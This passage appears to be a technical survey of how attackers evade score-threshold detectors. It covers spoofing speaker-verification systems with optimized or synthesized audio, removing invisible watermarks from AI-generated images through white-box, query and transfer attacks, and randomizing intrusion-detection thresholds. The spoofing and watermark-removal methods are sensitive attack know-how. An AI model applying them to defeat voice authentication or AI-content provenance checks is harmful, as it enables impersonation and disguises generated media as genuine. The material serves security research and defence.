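Because of the 0.04 error, the attacker uses 10% more distortion and 10% more queries. Noise power grows with the square of the distortion, so it rises by 21%. The attack may succeed even if the score can't reach 0.64. With a budget of 0.0021, the score would stop at 0.62, which is below the attacker's target but high enough for the system to accept the attacker.

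An estimate of 0.56 is too low by the same amount, so if an attacker prepares ten recordings that stop at that score, the system rejects all ten. If the attacker instead submits one recording and raises its score by 0.02 after each rejection, the system rejects it at 0.56 and 0.58 and accepts it at 0.60, although those two rejections might lock the account.

The precision of the estimate matters less when something distorts the recording on its way to the system. In another test, Chen and colleagues played altered recordings through a loudspeaker a metre from a phone's microphone, then submitted what the phone had recorded. They raised ε to 0.05. For verification on the GMM system, where τ was only 0.091, they used κ = 3, an overshoot that makes an error of 0.0026 in the estimate negligible. The system accepted all of these recordings. The i-vector system, attacked with κ = 4, accepted 76%.

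Overshoot also protected recordings against simple processing. When an open-set system reduced the sampling rate of incoming audio to 90% of its original value and then restored it, the success rate of recordings made with κ = 0 fell from 99% to 17%. Recordings made with a larger κ succeeded as often as before.

### Searching over voices instead of waveforms

In a March 2026 study, Hwang and colleagues reduce the number of queries by searching over voice embeddings instead of audio samples. An embedding is a short list of numbers that summarises a voice, and speaker recognisers compare voices by comparing their embeddings. A three-second recording has 48,000 samples, and most changes to them have little effect on who seems to be speaking. The embeddings in the study have only 512 numbers, and a speech synthesiser turns each one into a recording. The attacker needs no recording of the victim.

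An ordinary synthesiser doesn't follow the embedding closely enough. When Hwang and colleagues gave YourTTS an embedding, the similarity between the embedding and the resulting voice averaged only 0.40. They retrained the synthesiser to reproduce the embedding and preserve the similarities between different speakers, which raised the average to 0.84. Training it only to reproduce the embedding raised the average to 0.90, but the attack then succeeded only 6% of the time against one of the target systems. The synthesiser had probably learned quirks of the attacker's own recogniser, which was used to measure the similarity.

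Hwang and colleagues' search takes the threshold τ as an input and stops as soon as the score reaches it. The assumption that τ is known is mild if the system also returns decisions, because the attacker could stop at the first acceptance instead.

They tested five recent recognisers at two thresholds each. At the looser one, the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal, at 0.8% to 1.5% depending on the system. The stricter one minimises a weighted cost of the two errors. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the looser thresholds are between 0.33 and 0.39 and the stricter ones between 0.45 and 0.51. These are averages over the five systems:

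| What the attacker searches | Success, looser τ | Queries | Success, stricter τ | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 100% | 6,300 | 100% | 13,600 |
| Embedding, ordinary synthesiser | 97% | 4,400 | 73% | 11,000 |
| Embedding, retrained synthesiser | 100% | 300 | 100% | 800 |

The waveform search resembles FAKEBOB but starts from random noise and has no limit on the change. Hwang and colleagues also reproduced FAKEBOB, with its usual ε of 0.002, at the looser thresholds. It succeeded in 181 of 250 trials and used about 13,400 queries per attack, not counting any used to estimate τ. Their own method succeeded in 199 of 250. They don't say which version they compared, but the success rates are close to those of a second version that needs only 50 queries.

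That version doesn't search at all. The attacker submits 50 recordings of very different voices and notes the scores. If the attacker's recogniser and the target behave alike, each score is approximately

sᵢ ≈ vᵢ · v,

where vᵢ is the known embedding of recording i and v is the victim's unknown embedding. The attacker solves the 50 equations for v by least squares and synthesises a single recording from the answer. Fifty equations can't determine 512 numbers, so the answer is rough. Its expected cosine with the true embedding is about √(50/512) = 0.31, and Hwang and colleagues measured 0.30 to 0.32. Even so, the attack succeeded 62% to 92% of the time at the looser thresholds, without using τ.

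The comparison with FAKEBOB isn't entirely fair, because FAKEBOB's recording must still sound like the original speaker, while the synthesised one can sound like anyone. A defender can also try to detect synthetic speech, although the one detector that Hwang and colleagues tried flagged only 13% of their synthesised recordings, compared with 8% of genuine ones.

### What a stricter threshold changes

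Raising τ makes an attacker who can keep searching use more queries but may not stop the attack. When Chen and colleagues lowered the i-vector system's false acceptance rate from 11% to 2.2%, the average number of queries rose from 4,200 to 6,000, but the success rate stayed at 99%. The attack with the retrained synthesiser also kept its 100% success rate at the stricter thresholds. A stricter threshold is much more effective against the 50-query attack, which makes only one recording. That attack's success rate fell from 92% to 60% on the most vulnerable system, and from 68% to 17% on another.

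A low false acceptance rate is weak evidence of how a system will handle recordings that someone has optimised. *Dictionary Attacks on Speaker Verification* (Marras, Korus and colleagues, 2022) studies "master voices", recordings that match many people by chance. The attacker doesn't choose a victim or need a voice sample from anyone enrolled in the target system. Instead, the attacker starts with an ordinary recording and alters it to raise its average similarity to a large collection of other people's voices.

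Master voices matched on average 69% of women and 38% of men in a separate group of speakers when the threshold was set for a false acceptance rate of 1%. The attacker in this test had full knowledge of the recogniser. In a further comparison on the same recogniser, attacks that estimated the gradient from scores matched 59% of speakers, while attacks that used the exact gradient with similar distortion matched 85%.

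Knowing τ might make master voices more effective. Marras and colleagues aim to match as many people as possible, which depends on the threshold, but their search maximises average similarity, which doesn't. Suppose τ is 0.60 and a recording has similarities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0.90 to three people. Its average is 0.63, but it matches only one of them. A recording with a similarity of 0.61 to each has a lower average but matches all three. The spammer who minimised the sum of three scores made the same mistake. Marras and colleagues don't test how many matches their search loses this way.

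### Hiding scores, rounding them and limiting attempts

Microsoft's Azure service returned a decision and one of three confidence levels, but no score. Chen and colleagues could no longer run FAKEBOB on the service directly, so they built recordings on their own GMM system and tested whether these would transfer. In open-set identification, 26% of the recordings passed as the intended speaker at ε = 0.05, and 34% did at ε = 0.1. Azure's verification service rejected 190 of 200 recordings as too noisy and accepted one of the other ten. Chen and colleagues report a 10% success rate, which counts only those ten recordings. The rate for all 200 is 0.5%.

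These results show the effect of hiding scores on only one attack. Hwang and colleagues list an earlier attack, Occam, that uses only decisions and needs a recording of the victim and at least 10,000 queries. They also point out that hiding scores may be impossible when verification runs on a device the attacker controls, because the attacker can read the score before the system compares it with τ.

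The evidence on rounding is indirect, as none of the three studies tests it. Rounding should hinder FAKEBOB, which compares scores for recordings that differ only by faint noise. If the scores round to the same number, the comparison doesn't show which change raises the score. Rounding also removes the guarantee that the threshold estimate is high enough to ensure acceptance. With τ at 0.60 and scores rounded to one decimal place, recordings that score 0.56 and 0.62 both show 0.6, but the system accepts only the second. The attacker can still ensure acceptance by aiming for a displayed score of 0.7, which means a true score of at least 0.65.

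Rounding the scores would probably do little against the 50-query attack. The attacker's recogniser already gives scores that differ from the target's by 0.07 to 0.08 on average for the same pair of recordings, and the attack still works. Rounding to one decimal place would add an average error of only about 0.025.

A limit on attempts looks more effective against attacks that learn from the victim's account. Even 100 attempts would be far too few for FAKEBOB. A limit of ten would leave the 50-query attack with ten equations, and the expected cosine with the victim's embedding would fall from 0.31 to 0.14. Chen and colleagues note that an attacker can spread queries over time, so the limit would have to apply to total failures, not just their rate.

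An attacker using master voices avoids such limits by searching beforehand, on other people's voices. The rates of 69% and 38% are for a single attempt. For systems that allow several, Marras and colleagues propose choosing each new recording to match as many as possible of the people the earlier ones didn't match. The attacker still needs a good copy of the recogniser or access to its scores, since master voices made by altering a waveform generally didn't transfer from one recogniser to another.

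## Watermark detection with a known decoder and an unknown threshold

Companies that generate images can hide a watermark in them, a pattern too faint to see but detectable by a program. Someone who wants to pass off a generated image as a photograph has to remove the watermark before posting the image. They may have the program that reads the watermark but not know the threshold each platform's detector uses. They also can't just minimize the number of correct bits, because a watermark with nearly every bit wrong still reveals that the image was generated.

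### Matching bits

The watermark is a string w of n bits. An encoder hides w in an image, and a decoder D reads n bits from any image. The score is the bitwise accuracy, the share of decoded bits that match w. It is close to 1 for an unaltered watermarked image and about 0.5 for an image without a watermark.

Jiang, Zhang and Gong (2023), in *Evading Watermark based Detection of AI-Generated Content*, calculate the false positive rate without a sample of harmless images. If the owner picks w at random, each bit matches with probability ½, whatever the decoder returns. The number of matches K then follows the same distribution as the number of heads in n tosses of a fair coin, and

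FPR = P(K ≥ t) = Σ C(n, k) / 2ⁿ, summed over k from t to n,

where t is the smallest number of matches that the detector flags. For a 30-bit watermark:

| Matches needed for a flag | False positive rate | Wrong bits needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 26 or more | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 |
| 25 or more | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 |
| 22 or more | 0.8% | 9 |
| 20 or more | 4.9% | 11 |
| 16 or more | 43% | 15 |

An operator who accepts at most one false alarm in 10,000 images therefore has to require 26 matches. (Jiang and colleagues give this threshold as 0.83 and flag scores above it. The unrounded value must be 25/30, because a threshold of exactly 0.83 would also flag 25 matches.)

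If all 30 bits match at the start, an attacker who knows that the detector requires 26 matches needs to flip only 5 bits. An attacker who wants to be safe at any threshold aims to flip 15, because a detector that flagged images with 15 matches would also flag more than half of all images without a watermark. Flipping only 5 is risky if the image will pass through several platforms, since a platform that tolerates false alarms on 1% of unwatermarked images can flag any image with 22 or more matches.

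Knowing the threshold helps an attacker less when the watermark is longer. If a 256-bit detector allows one false alarm in 10,000, an attacker who knows the threshold needs about 97 wrong bits, while one who aims for chance-level accuracy needs 128. That is a quarter fewer, compared with two thirds fewer in the 30-bit case.

### Flipping every bit

Jiang and colleagues' white-box attacker has the decoder but knows neither w nor the threshold. An attacker could get the decoder if the company publishes it, as with Stable Diffusion, or if someone leaks it or extracts it from an app. Platforms that share a decoder can set different thresholds, so the attacker wants an image that none of them flags. Without w, the attacker can't calculate the exact score, but decoding the unaltered image gives a good estimate of w. If the detector flags that image for having 26 or more matches, at most 4 of its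 decoded bits are wrong.

An attacker can look for the smallest change that flips every decoded bit. An image with 28 matches out of 30 then has only 2, so it evades a one-sided detector, which flags only high scores, at any threshold above half the bits. But 2 matches are as unlikely to occur by chance as 28, so Jiang and colleagues propose a two-sided detector, which flags images with at least t matches or at most n − t, where n is the number of bits. With n = 30 and t = 26, it also flags images with 4 or fewer matches.

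Flipping every bit turns K matches into n − K. This attack always succeeds against a one-sided detector, but a two-sided detector flags the altered image whenever it flagged the original. The second cut-off doubles the false positive rate to 5.9 × 10⁻⁵, which is still below one in 10,000, so the operator can keep the 26-match rule.

In the spam filter example, an attacker with a fixed budget does best by making the score as low as possible, but the proof of this relies on the system flagging only high scores. A two-sided detector in effect scores an image by |K − n/2|, the distance between K and the value expected by chance, so flipping every bit doesn't change the score. The same proof applies to this score, so the attacker needs to know that the detector has two cut-offs, but not where they are.

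### Aiming for a random string

Jiang and colleagues' main white-box attack picks a random target bit string and changes the image until the decoder returns nearly that string. It uses projected gradient descent on the decoder's outputs before they are rounded to bits. An outer binary search finds the smallest L∞ limit on the change at which the attack works.

A random string matches w in about half its bits, whatever w is. If the decoder returns the random target exactly, the number of matches has the same distribution as for an unwatermarked image. The probability of evasion is then 1 minus the false positive rate of the two-sided detector, which is 99.994% for the 26-match rule. Lowering the threshold detects more of the attacked images but flags the same share of unwatermarked images. At a threshold of 0.6, the detector flags 20% of each.

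The attack accepts a decoded string that differs from the target in at most a share ε of its bits. Such a difference can change the number of matches with w by at most εn, so Jiang and colleagues prove that

P(evasion) ≥ 2B((τ − ε)n) − 1,

where B(x) is the probability of at most x heads in n coin tosses, with x rounded down. Their ε of 0.01 allows no wrong bits in a 30-bit string. The bound is 99.97% for the 26-match rule and 64% at a threshold of 0.6, where the true probability is 80%. For 256 bits and the same threshold of 0.6, it is 99.7%, because a longer random string is more likely to match close to half its bits.

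The attacker could also flip 15 of the decoded bits. Jiang and colleagues avoid relying on the decoded string because it may differ from w, but the difference is small for any image that the detector flags for a high score. If the image starts with at least 26 matches, flipping any 15 bits leaves between 11 and 19, which always evades detection under the 26-match rule. The attacker could therefore choose the bits that are easiest to change, whereas a random target also requires changing harder ones.

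The experiments used photographs of 128 × 128 pixels and two neural watermarks, HiDDeN with 30 bits and UDH with 256. The attack doesn't use the threshold, so its perturbation was the same at every threshold. Blurring, added noise, JPEG compression and changes in brightness all needed much larger perturbations to evade detection as often. Training the decoder on altered images forced the attacker to make larger changes but did not lower the evasion rate. Stable Diffusion's own watermark at the time, which had 136 bits and used no neural network, was much weaker, and JPEG compression at a quality of about 80 reduced its bitwise accuracy to chance.

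### Using the detector's answers

Jiang and colleagues use HopSkipJump, a label-only attack that follows the decision boundary, when the attacker lacks the decoder but can submit images to a detector that returns only yes or no. They start from a JPEG-compressed copy of the image instead of random noise and stop when the perturbation has grown for several consecutive rounds. Every intermediate image evades the detector, so the attack always succeeds against that detector, though not necessarily against a stricter one.

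With 30 queries and the 26-match rule, the average L∞ perturbation was 0.032 of the full brightness range, or about 8 levels out of 255. Added noise required a perturbation of 0.109 to evade detection nearly as reliably, and JPEG compression required 0.211.

The perturbation grew as the threshold fell, because the attacker had to flip more bits. With 30 bits, evading detection takes 3 wrong bits at a threshold of 0.9 and 12 at 0.6. At 0.9, the query attack made smaller changes than the white-box attack with a random target, so knowing where to stop helped more than having the decoder. The white-box attack made smaller changes at 0.6. Switching to a two-sided detector made little difference to the query attack, because that attack stops at the upper cut-off.

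Other watermarks have held up better. *AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) reports that watermarks strongly resisted HopSkipJump and the Square Attack, especially Smoothed StegaStamp, which has a proven guarantee against small perturbations. The attacks either changed the image a lot or rarely succeeded. None of the detectors in that study withstood white-box attacks.

An attacker can also use the detector's answers only to choose among finished images. *A Baseline Method for Removing Invisible Image Watermarks using Deep Image Prior* (Liang, Li and Sun, 2025) trains a new neural network to reproduce a single watermarked image. The network learns the broad shapes before the fine detail, which often includes the watermark. The attacker saves the network's output at each step, up to about a thousand images, then submits them to the detector and keeps those in which it finds no watermark.

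Yes-or-no answers help attackers in the same way with text. In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026), the attacker tries rewordings of increasing strength and keeps the first one the detector does not flag. This takes one query per attempt and changes the text less than rewording it without feedback. Against a fully public detector, rewording removed the watermark nearly every time.

### Oracle attacks and older defences

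By the 1990s, watermark researchers were studying attacks that use only a detector's yes-or-no answers, which they call oracle attacks. Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2018) show in *Forgotten Siblings* that an oracle attack on a watermark and a label-only attack on a classifier both look for the smallest change that flips the decision, although the two fields had developed their methods separately. The Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack, published in 2006, makes tiny changes around a point on the decision boundary and uses the detector's answers to estimate the boundary's slope and curvature. It needs no knowledge of how the detector computes its score.

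Quiring and colleagues also list defences that one field could borrow from the other. Some watermark detectors answer at random near the boundary, but an attacker can get around this by following the points where "yes" has a fixed probability. Other detectors add small dents to the boundary, called snake traps, to stop attackers who move along it at random.

Images submitted during an oracle attack often look unnatural, and another defence makes use of this. Quiring and colleagues' "1½-detector" first checks whether an image resembles ordinary variations of the watermarked original, such as compressed or brightened copies. If it does not, the detector answers at random. On 50 small grey images with a simple watermark, the Blind Newton attack always succeeded without the defence. With a suitable limit on how unusual an image could be, the attack never succeeded, and the detector still accepted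 all the ordinary variations tested.

That result may not carry over to newer attacks. Jiang and colleagues' query attack starts from a JPEG-compressed copy, one of the variations that the 1½-detector learns to accept, and then moves closer to the original. The check also needs examples of variations for each image it protects, which would be hard to provide for a service that generates millions of images.

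A detector can also count the queries that fall close to its threshold, where honest users rarely have reason to submit images. Quiring and colleagues tested this on attackers trying to copy decision trees. The defence blocked the attackers after they recovered 9% to 20% of a tree's leaves. When the attackers sent 40 random decoys with each real query, they recovered the smallest tree completely and 8% to 48% of the others.

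### Attacks without the decoder or the detector

Attackers who can't query the detector can train their own watermarking models, called surrogates. Jiang and colleagues tried this with a single surrogate, but it often decoded a different string than the target model did, and the evasion rate fell to zero at low thresholds. *A Transfer Attack to Image Watermarks* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses up to 100 surrogates to look for one perturbation that works on all of them. The attacker doesn't know the target's decoder, the watermark w, the length of w or the threshold.

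The attack returns to flipping bits. It tries to flip every bit of the string that each surrogate decodes from the watermarked image, but stops early, once the average share of flipped bits exceeds 1 − ε. This needed fewer surrogates and smaller perturbations than aiming for random strings, because the bits that flip most easily can flip first.

The choice of ε determines the overshoot. With ε = 0.1, the attack flips more than 90% of the surrogates' bits. If the same share flipped in a 30-bit target whose bits all matched w at first, at most 3 would still match, and a two-sided detector would flag the image. In Hu and colleagues' experiments with this setting, the evasion rate rose and then fell as they added surrogates, because better transfer eventually pushed the score past the lower cut-off.

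These are some of the results for two target networks, a small convolutional network (CNN) and a more complex ResNet, when all the surrogates were 30-bit CNNs:

| Target | Surrogates | Average L∞ perturbation | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, 30 bits | 40 | 0.09 | 100% |
| ResNet, 30 bits | 40 | 0.08 | 85% |
| ResNet, 30 bits | 60 | 0.14 | 100% |
| ResNet, 64 bits | 100 | 0.15 | 85% |

The longer watermark is harder to remove partly because its threshold is closer to chance. With at most one false alarm in 10,000, a two-sided 64-bit detector flags 48 or more matches, so the attacker has to make 17 bits wrong, or 27% of the string, compared with 17% for a 30-bit watermark.

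In a further test, half the surrogates were built on HiDDeN and half on StegaStamp, and the attack evaded all five watermarking methods at least 77% of the time. Two of the five had proven guarantees against small perturbations, but the attack's perturbations were too large for the guarantees to apply. A perturbation of 0.15 is 38 brightness levels, far more than the 8 levels in Jiang and colleagues' query attack, although the two studies used different models. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well the attack would work against a completely new kind of watermark.

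### Newer attacks on known decoders

*LiBRA* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker has the decoder and the watermark w, but doesn't know the detector's significance level, the false positive limit that determines its two cut-offs. For each bit, the attack converts the decoder's raw output into a confidence between 0 and 1 that the bit matches w. It steers the average confidence towards a value near ½ and pushes it back up if it falls too low. Because it targets the average, it can change whichever bits affect the picture least.

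An average confidence of 0.5 doesn't guarantee that half the bits match. Suppose 26 of 30 bits match with a confidence of 0.52 each, and the other 4 don't match, with a confidence of 0.37 each. The average is 0.5, but the detector counts 26 matches and flags the image. Ye and colleagues therefore check each finished image with the detector's own two-sided test.

On four watermarking systems, the new attack evaded two-sided detection far more often and preserved the image better than an inversion attack, which kept pushing towards the opposite string. On one system, extending the search from 25 to 100 rounds further damaged the images from the inversion attack but not those from the new attack. When the new attack and Jiang and colleagues' 2023 random-target attack searched the same compressed representation of the image, they evaded detection about equally often with similar image quality,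 and the new attack was faster. Most of the improvement in evasion and quality therefore comes from aiming for chance-level bit accuracy, which the 2023 attack already did without knowing w.

Some attackers don't need the decoder. Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026), in *Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, write a second watermark over the first. This lowers bit accuracy by 25% to 48% when combined with a classifier that identifies the existing watermark. Whether that is enough to evade detection depends on the watermark's length. If accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, a 30-bit watermark has 22 or 23 matches left, too few for the 26-match rule to flag it. A 256-bit watermark has 192 left, and a detector with the same limit on false alarms would still flag it.

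### New watermarks against an old one

Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, compare two recent neural watermarks, VideoSeal and TrustMark, with Broken Arrows, a 2008 scheme that uses a secret key and no neural network. Their detectors use the raw outputs r instead of counting bits. The score is

|r·k| / ‖r‖,

where k is a secret direction of length 1. The absolute value makes the detector two-sided, since reversing r leaves the score unchanged. The threshold allows one false alarm in a million images.

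Gesny and Giboulot's white-box attacker knows the threshold and looks for the smallest change that gets past it. They measure the change by its peak signal-to-noise ratio, where each additional 20 decibels (dB) means a change ten times smaller. Removing the neural watermarks took a change of about 60 dB, typically a quarter of a brightness level per pixel. Removing Broken Arrows from every image took about 40 dB, or 2.6 levels, even though the attacker also had its key and a formula for the best attack. As with the Carlini–Wagner attack, saving the image could undo a change as small as a quarter of a level, so the attacker might need to go somewhat past the threshold.

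With 2,000 yes-or-no queries, the neural watermarks were again easier to remove than Broken Arrows, by nearly 15 dB. But VideoSeal was harder to remove than Broken Arrows when the attacker could accept more visible damage and used another measure in place of the detector.

Quiring and colleagues had earlier removed Broken Arrows from all 250 of their test images, with an average change of 39 dB from the unmarked originals. They trained a substitute network on 40,000 images, half of them watermarked with the same key. Gesny and Giboulot use a new key for every image, so an attacker would not have this kind of training set.

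Lowering the threshold forces attackers to remove more of the watermark, but it also makes it easier to forge a company's watermark on an image the company did not generate. *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation* (2026) tests both removal and forgery on a watermark called BitMark. In some settings where the attacker lacked the original model, the scores of images after watermark removal overlapped with those of forged images, so no single threshold could catch all the former and reject all the forgeries.

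## Intrusion and novelty detectors whose threshold is random or recomputed

*Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (Lisý, Kessl and Pevný, 2014) illustrates the problem with a fixed threshold using the example of an attacker guessing a server's password. The server's owner runs an intrusion detection system and has to choose how many login attempts per second are worth investigating. If the threshold is high, the attacker gets many guesses, and if it is low, the owner wastes time on users who have forgotten their passwords. At any fixed threshold, an attacker who knows it can guess at a rate just below it without being detected.

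The score here is the number of login attempts per second. The attacker doesn't want the lowest possible score, because slower guessing is less likely to find the password. A random threshold can therefore make a difference to the attacker, although it makes none to a spammer with a single message and a fixed budget, who does want the lowest possible score.

### A game over thresholds

In Lisý and colleagues' model, the defender picks a threshold and the attacker picks an attack strength t. If t is at or below the threshold, the system misses the attack and the attacker gets a reward r(t), which never decreases as t increases. If t is above the threshold, the system flags the attack and the attacker incurs a penalty p, such as having an IP address blocked. An attacker who doesn't attack gets 0.

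The defender can draw the threshold at random. Let D(t) be the probability that the threshold drawn lies below t, which is also the probability that the system flags an attack of strength t. The attacker's expected payoff is

(1 − D(t)) · r(t) − D(t) · p.

The factor 1 − D(t) plays the same role as the spammer's belief about a hidden τ, except that the defender chooses the distribution. With a fixed threshold, D jumps from 0 to 1, and the best attack is right at the jump.

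Suppose the password guesser gains 1 for each guess per second and loses 2 if flagged. The owner can set the threshold at 10 attempts per second, where false alarms cost 1, or at 5, where they cost 3. An attack that the system misses costs the owner as much as the attacker gains. These are the owner's total costs:

| Threshold | Attack at 5 guesses per second | Attack at 10 guesses per second |
|---|---|---|
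| 5 | 3 + 5 = 8 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 + 5 = 6 | 1 + 10 = 11 |

If the owner always uses a threshold of 10, the attacker guesses at 10 and the owner's loss is 11; if the owner always uses 5, the attacker guesses at 5 and the loss is 8. If the owner instead uses the low threshold a share q of the time, guessing at 10 is worth 10(1 − q) − 2q to the attacker, while guessing at 5 always gets through and is worth 5. The two are equal at q = 5/12. When q is just above that, guessing at 5 is worth more, so the attacker slows down to 5, and the owner's average loss is about (5/12) · 8 + (7/12) · 6 = 6.83. The owner then faces the weaker attack but still uses the high threshold, which raises few false alarms, about 58% of the time.

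This still holds if the attacker knows q, but not if they know each day's threshold in advance. Knowing the thresholds would raise the attacker's average from 5 guesses per second to 7.9.

### Announcing the distribution

The figure of 6.83 applies when the owner commits to q and the attacker responds to it. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player announces a strategy and the other chooses the best response to it. In a Nash equilibrium, both players choose at the same time, and neither could do better by changing strategy alone.

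If the attacker always guessed at 5, an owner who had made no commitment would use the high threshold every time, for a cost of 6, and the attacker would then go back to 10. In the Nash equilibrium, the owner still uses the low threshold 5/12 of the time, but the attacker guesses at 10 a fifth of the time and the owner's cost is 7. Publishing the distribution therefore helps the owner slightly. Lisý and colleagues consider the Stackelberg version more realistic for a detector that everyone knows, since attackers can run their own copy to check that an attack will pass.

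### Making every attack worthless

A defender may prefer to remove the incentive to attack altogether. Lisý and colleagues give an example with r(t) = 1 + t and p = 1. The attacker gains nothing at any strength if

(1 − D(t))(1 + t) − D(t) = 0, which gives D(t) = (t + 1)/(t + 2).

This rises from 1/2 at t = 0 to 3/5 at t = 1/2. In this example, the best threshold against attackers who don't adapt is 1/2, so the defender has no reason to go higher. The defender uses a threshold of 0, which flags everything, 50% of the time and a threshold of 1/2 40% of the time. The other 10% is spread over the thresholds between 0 and 1/2.

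In the example, a false alarm and a missed attack each add a loss of 1, and there are twice as many attackers who adapt as attackers who don't. A fixed threshold of 1/2 gives a loss of 2.5, because every adaptive attack gets through. A fixed threshold of 0 gives a loss of 1, and the random threshold gives 0.78. The random threshold also flags 78% of harmless inputs, so nobody would use it in practice. Lisý and colleagues use the example to prove that the best strategy can require infinitely many thresholds. A finite set leaves gaps, and the defender has to cover each gap by using the threshold at its lower end more often. The resulting increase in loss can be small, though. With only the thresholds 0 and 1/2, used 60% and 40% of the time, the loss is 0.80.

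Randomising between thresholds is also an old way to repair a ROC curve. If the curve sags between two points, mixing the thresholds at those points catches more attacks than using the threshold in the sag, at the same false positive rate. Lisý and colleagues point out that this repair fails when attackers adapt, because they switch from attacks of the strength set by the threshold in the sag to attacks at one of the two ends, which may be much more damaging.

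### Savings on a real intrusion detector

Lisý and colleagues tested their method on ROC curves from a real intrusion detection system. They assumed equal numbers of adaptive and other attackers, a reward of up to 10 and a penalty of 2. Across 34 curves, compared with the best fixed threshold, randomising lowered the defender's expected cost by 5% to 20% (15% on average) in the Stackelberg version and by 0.5% to 14% (9% on average) in the Nash version.

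They describe two further curves in more detail, for detectors of password guessing and of Skype supernodes. The defender used the high threshold suited to attackers who don't adapt 54% of the time, but used lower ones often enough to make adaptive attackers weaken their attacks by more than half. The defender used one of these lower thresholds 13.5% of the time, and it flags almost 80% of harmless traffic. Using it that often would flag about a tenth of all harmless traffic. An operator who can tolerate a false positive rate of only 1% could not use this strategy, and so might not get the same benefit.

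With a heavier penalty, the defender can use a low threshold less often. In the password example, raising the penalty from 2 to 10 lowers the required share of low thresholds from 42% to 25%. Lisý and colleagues found the same pattern when they mixed two thresholds and varied the penalty from 0.1 to 20. At a penalty of 5, the attacker stopped attacking if the defender used the lowest threshold often enough.

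### Which thresholds to mix

The guessing rate is both the detector's score and the source of the attacker's reward. But most detectors combine many features, and their scores may not rank attacks by reward. A random threshold on such a score could often flag worthless attacks and miss valuable ones.

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2017) let the defender use any rule for deciding which inputs to flag. With V possible inputs, there are 2ⱽ such rules. They prove that the defender loses nothing by considering only V + 1 of them, each of which flags an input x if the attacker's reward R(x) is at least a certain value. The defender should therefore threshold R(x), whatever features the detector uses.

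In this model, attackers keep the reward even if the system flags them, but they then incur a fixed penalty c. If one attack is worth 1 more than another, the attacker is indifferent between them only if the probability of being flagged is 1/c higher for the more valuable attack. The defender achieves this by choosing each threshold with a probability equal to the step in reward at that point, divided by c. In one example, each hit on a target is worth 1 and c is 120, so the defender chooses each threshold inside the range with probability 1/120. The range extends to the highest possible reward, even if harmless users almost never produce such inputs. Within this range, the attacker chooses each input in proportion to how often harmless users produce it.

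Dritsoula and colleagues acknowledge that the model doesn't suit spam filters, because the spammer gains nothing from a blocked message. It fits fake news and malicious apps better, because they can do harm before anyone removes them.

Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, allow more general payoffs. Suppose an input x is worth u(x) to the attacker if the system misses it and costs the attacker l(x) if the system flags it. The defender decides to hold the attacker's expected gain to at most G. If π(x) is the probability of flagging x, this requires

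(1 − π(x)) · u(x) − π(x) · l(x) ≤ G, or π(x) ≥ (u(x) − G) / (u(x) + l(x)).

To limit false alarms, the defender uses the smallest π(x) that satisfies this, or 0 if the formula gives a negative number. If several types of attacker have different payoffs, each type has its own G, and the defender uses the highest π(x) that any type requires. To flag each input with the right probability, the defender draws a threshold uniformly between 0 and 1 and flags x if π(x) is at least that high. The score is now π(x), and the threshold has the same distribution in every problem.

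This formula gives Lisý and colleagues' (t + 1)/(t + 2) when u = 1 + t, l = 1 and G = 0. With Dritsoula and colleagues' payoffs, it becomes (R(x) − G)/c, which rises by 1/120 for each extra hit.

Roussillon and Loiseau illustrate their method with 284,807 credit card payments. The thief gains the amount A of a payment that the bank misses and loses nothing if the bank flags it, so π = 1 − G/A. Blocking a genuine payment costs the bank a fixed fraction of the amount. The bank flags a €700 payment with a probability of about 0.9 when that fraction is 0.6%, and about 0.1 when it is 7.4%. By the formula, the thief can expect about €70 per attempt in the first case and €630 in the second. They stress that this is not a ready-made fraud detector. Their thief chooses only the amount, and the dataset's other features have no effect.

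Their defender can learn G from labelled examples without first estimating how harmless inputs are distributed, but must still know what each input is worth to an attacker. *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* (2015) uses machine learning to infer attackers' preferences and treats the decision about which inputs to act on as a separate step. That decision can be random and must respect operational limits.

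A wrong estimate of the payoffs can undo part of the benefit. If the password guesser's penalty is 1 instead of the estimated 2, guessing at 10 is worth 5.4 when q = 5/12, so the attacker returns to the stronger attack. The owner's loss then rises from 6.83 to 7.67, still slightly less than the 8 for the best fixed threshold.

### When the attacker can try again

In these examples, the attacker makes a single attempt. Suppose instead that the system flags an attack 60% of the time, draws a new threshold for every attempt, and does nothing to attackers it flags. The probability that at least one of five attempts gets through is

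1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.92,

and after ten attempts it is 0.99. A fixed threshold below the attack's score would have stopped them all.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, argue that defences against white-box attackers should avoid randomness where possible. They report that randomness can make a deployed defence less secure than its deterministic counterpart, and that removing it simplifies testing without weakening a defence that is truly robust. By contrast, Yang (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, found that adding randomness to both the training and the use of random forests made them harder to evade on intrusion and spam data. Both findings can be right, since a randomised defence may be harder to beat at first but easier to beat after many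 attempts.

How much retries help depends on the penalty. An attacker who repeats an attack of strength t until it succeeds can expect D/(1 − D) flags along the way, or 1.5 if the system flags 60% of attempts. The expected payoff is therefore

r − p · D/(1 − D) = [ (1 − D) · r − D · p ] / (1 − D).

The term in square brackets is the payoff from a single attempt. If every flag carries a penalty p for the attacker and the defender has made a single attempt worthless, repeated attempts are worthless too. With no penalty, an attacker who keeps trying eventually collects the full reward for any D below 1.

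Retries do more harm when the defender only wants to weaken the attack. At q = 5/12, a password guesser who needs one success can expect 10 − 2 · (5/7) = 8.6 from making 10 guesses per second, compared with 5 from the slower attack. To make this attacker slow down, the defender has to use the low threshold 71% of the time instead of 42%, which raises the defender's loss from 6.83 to 7.43.

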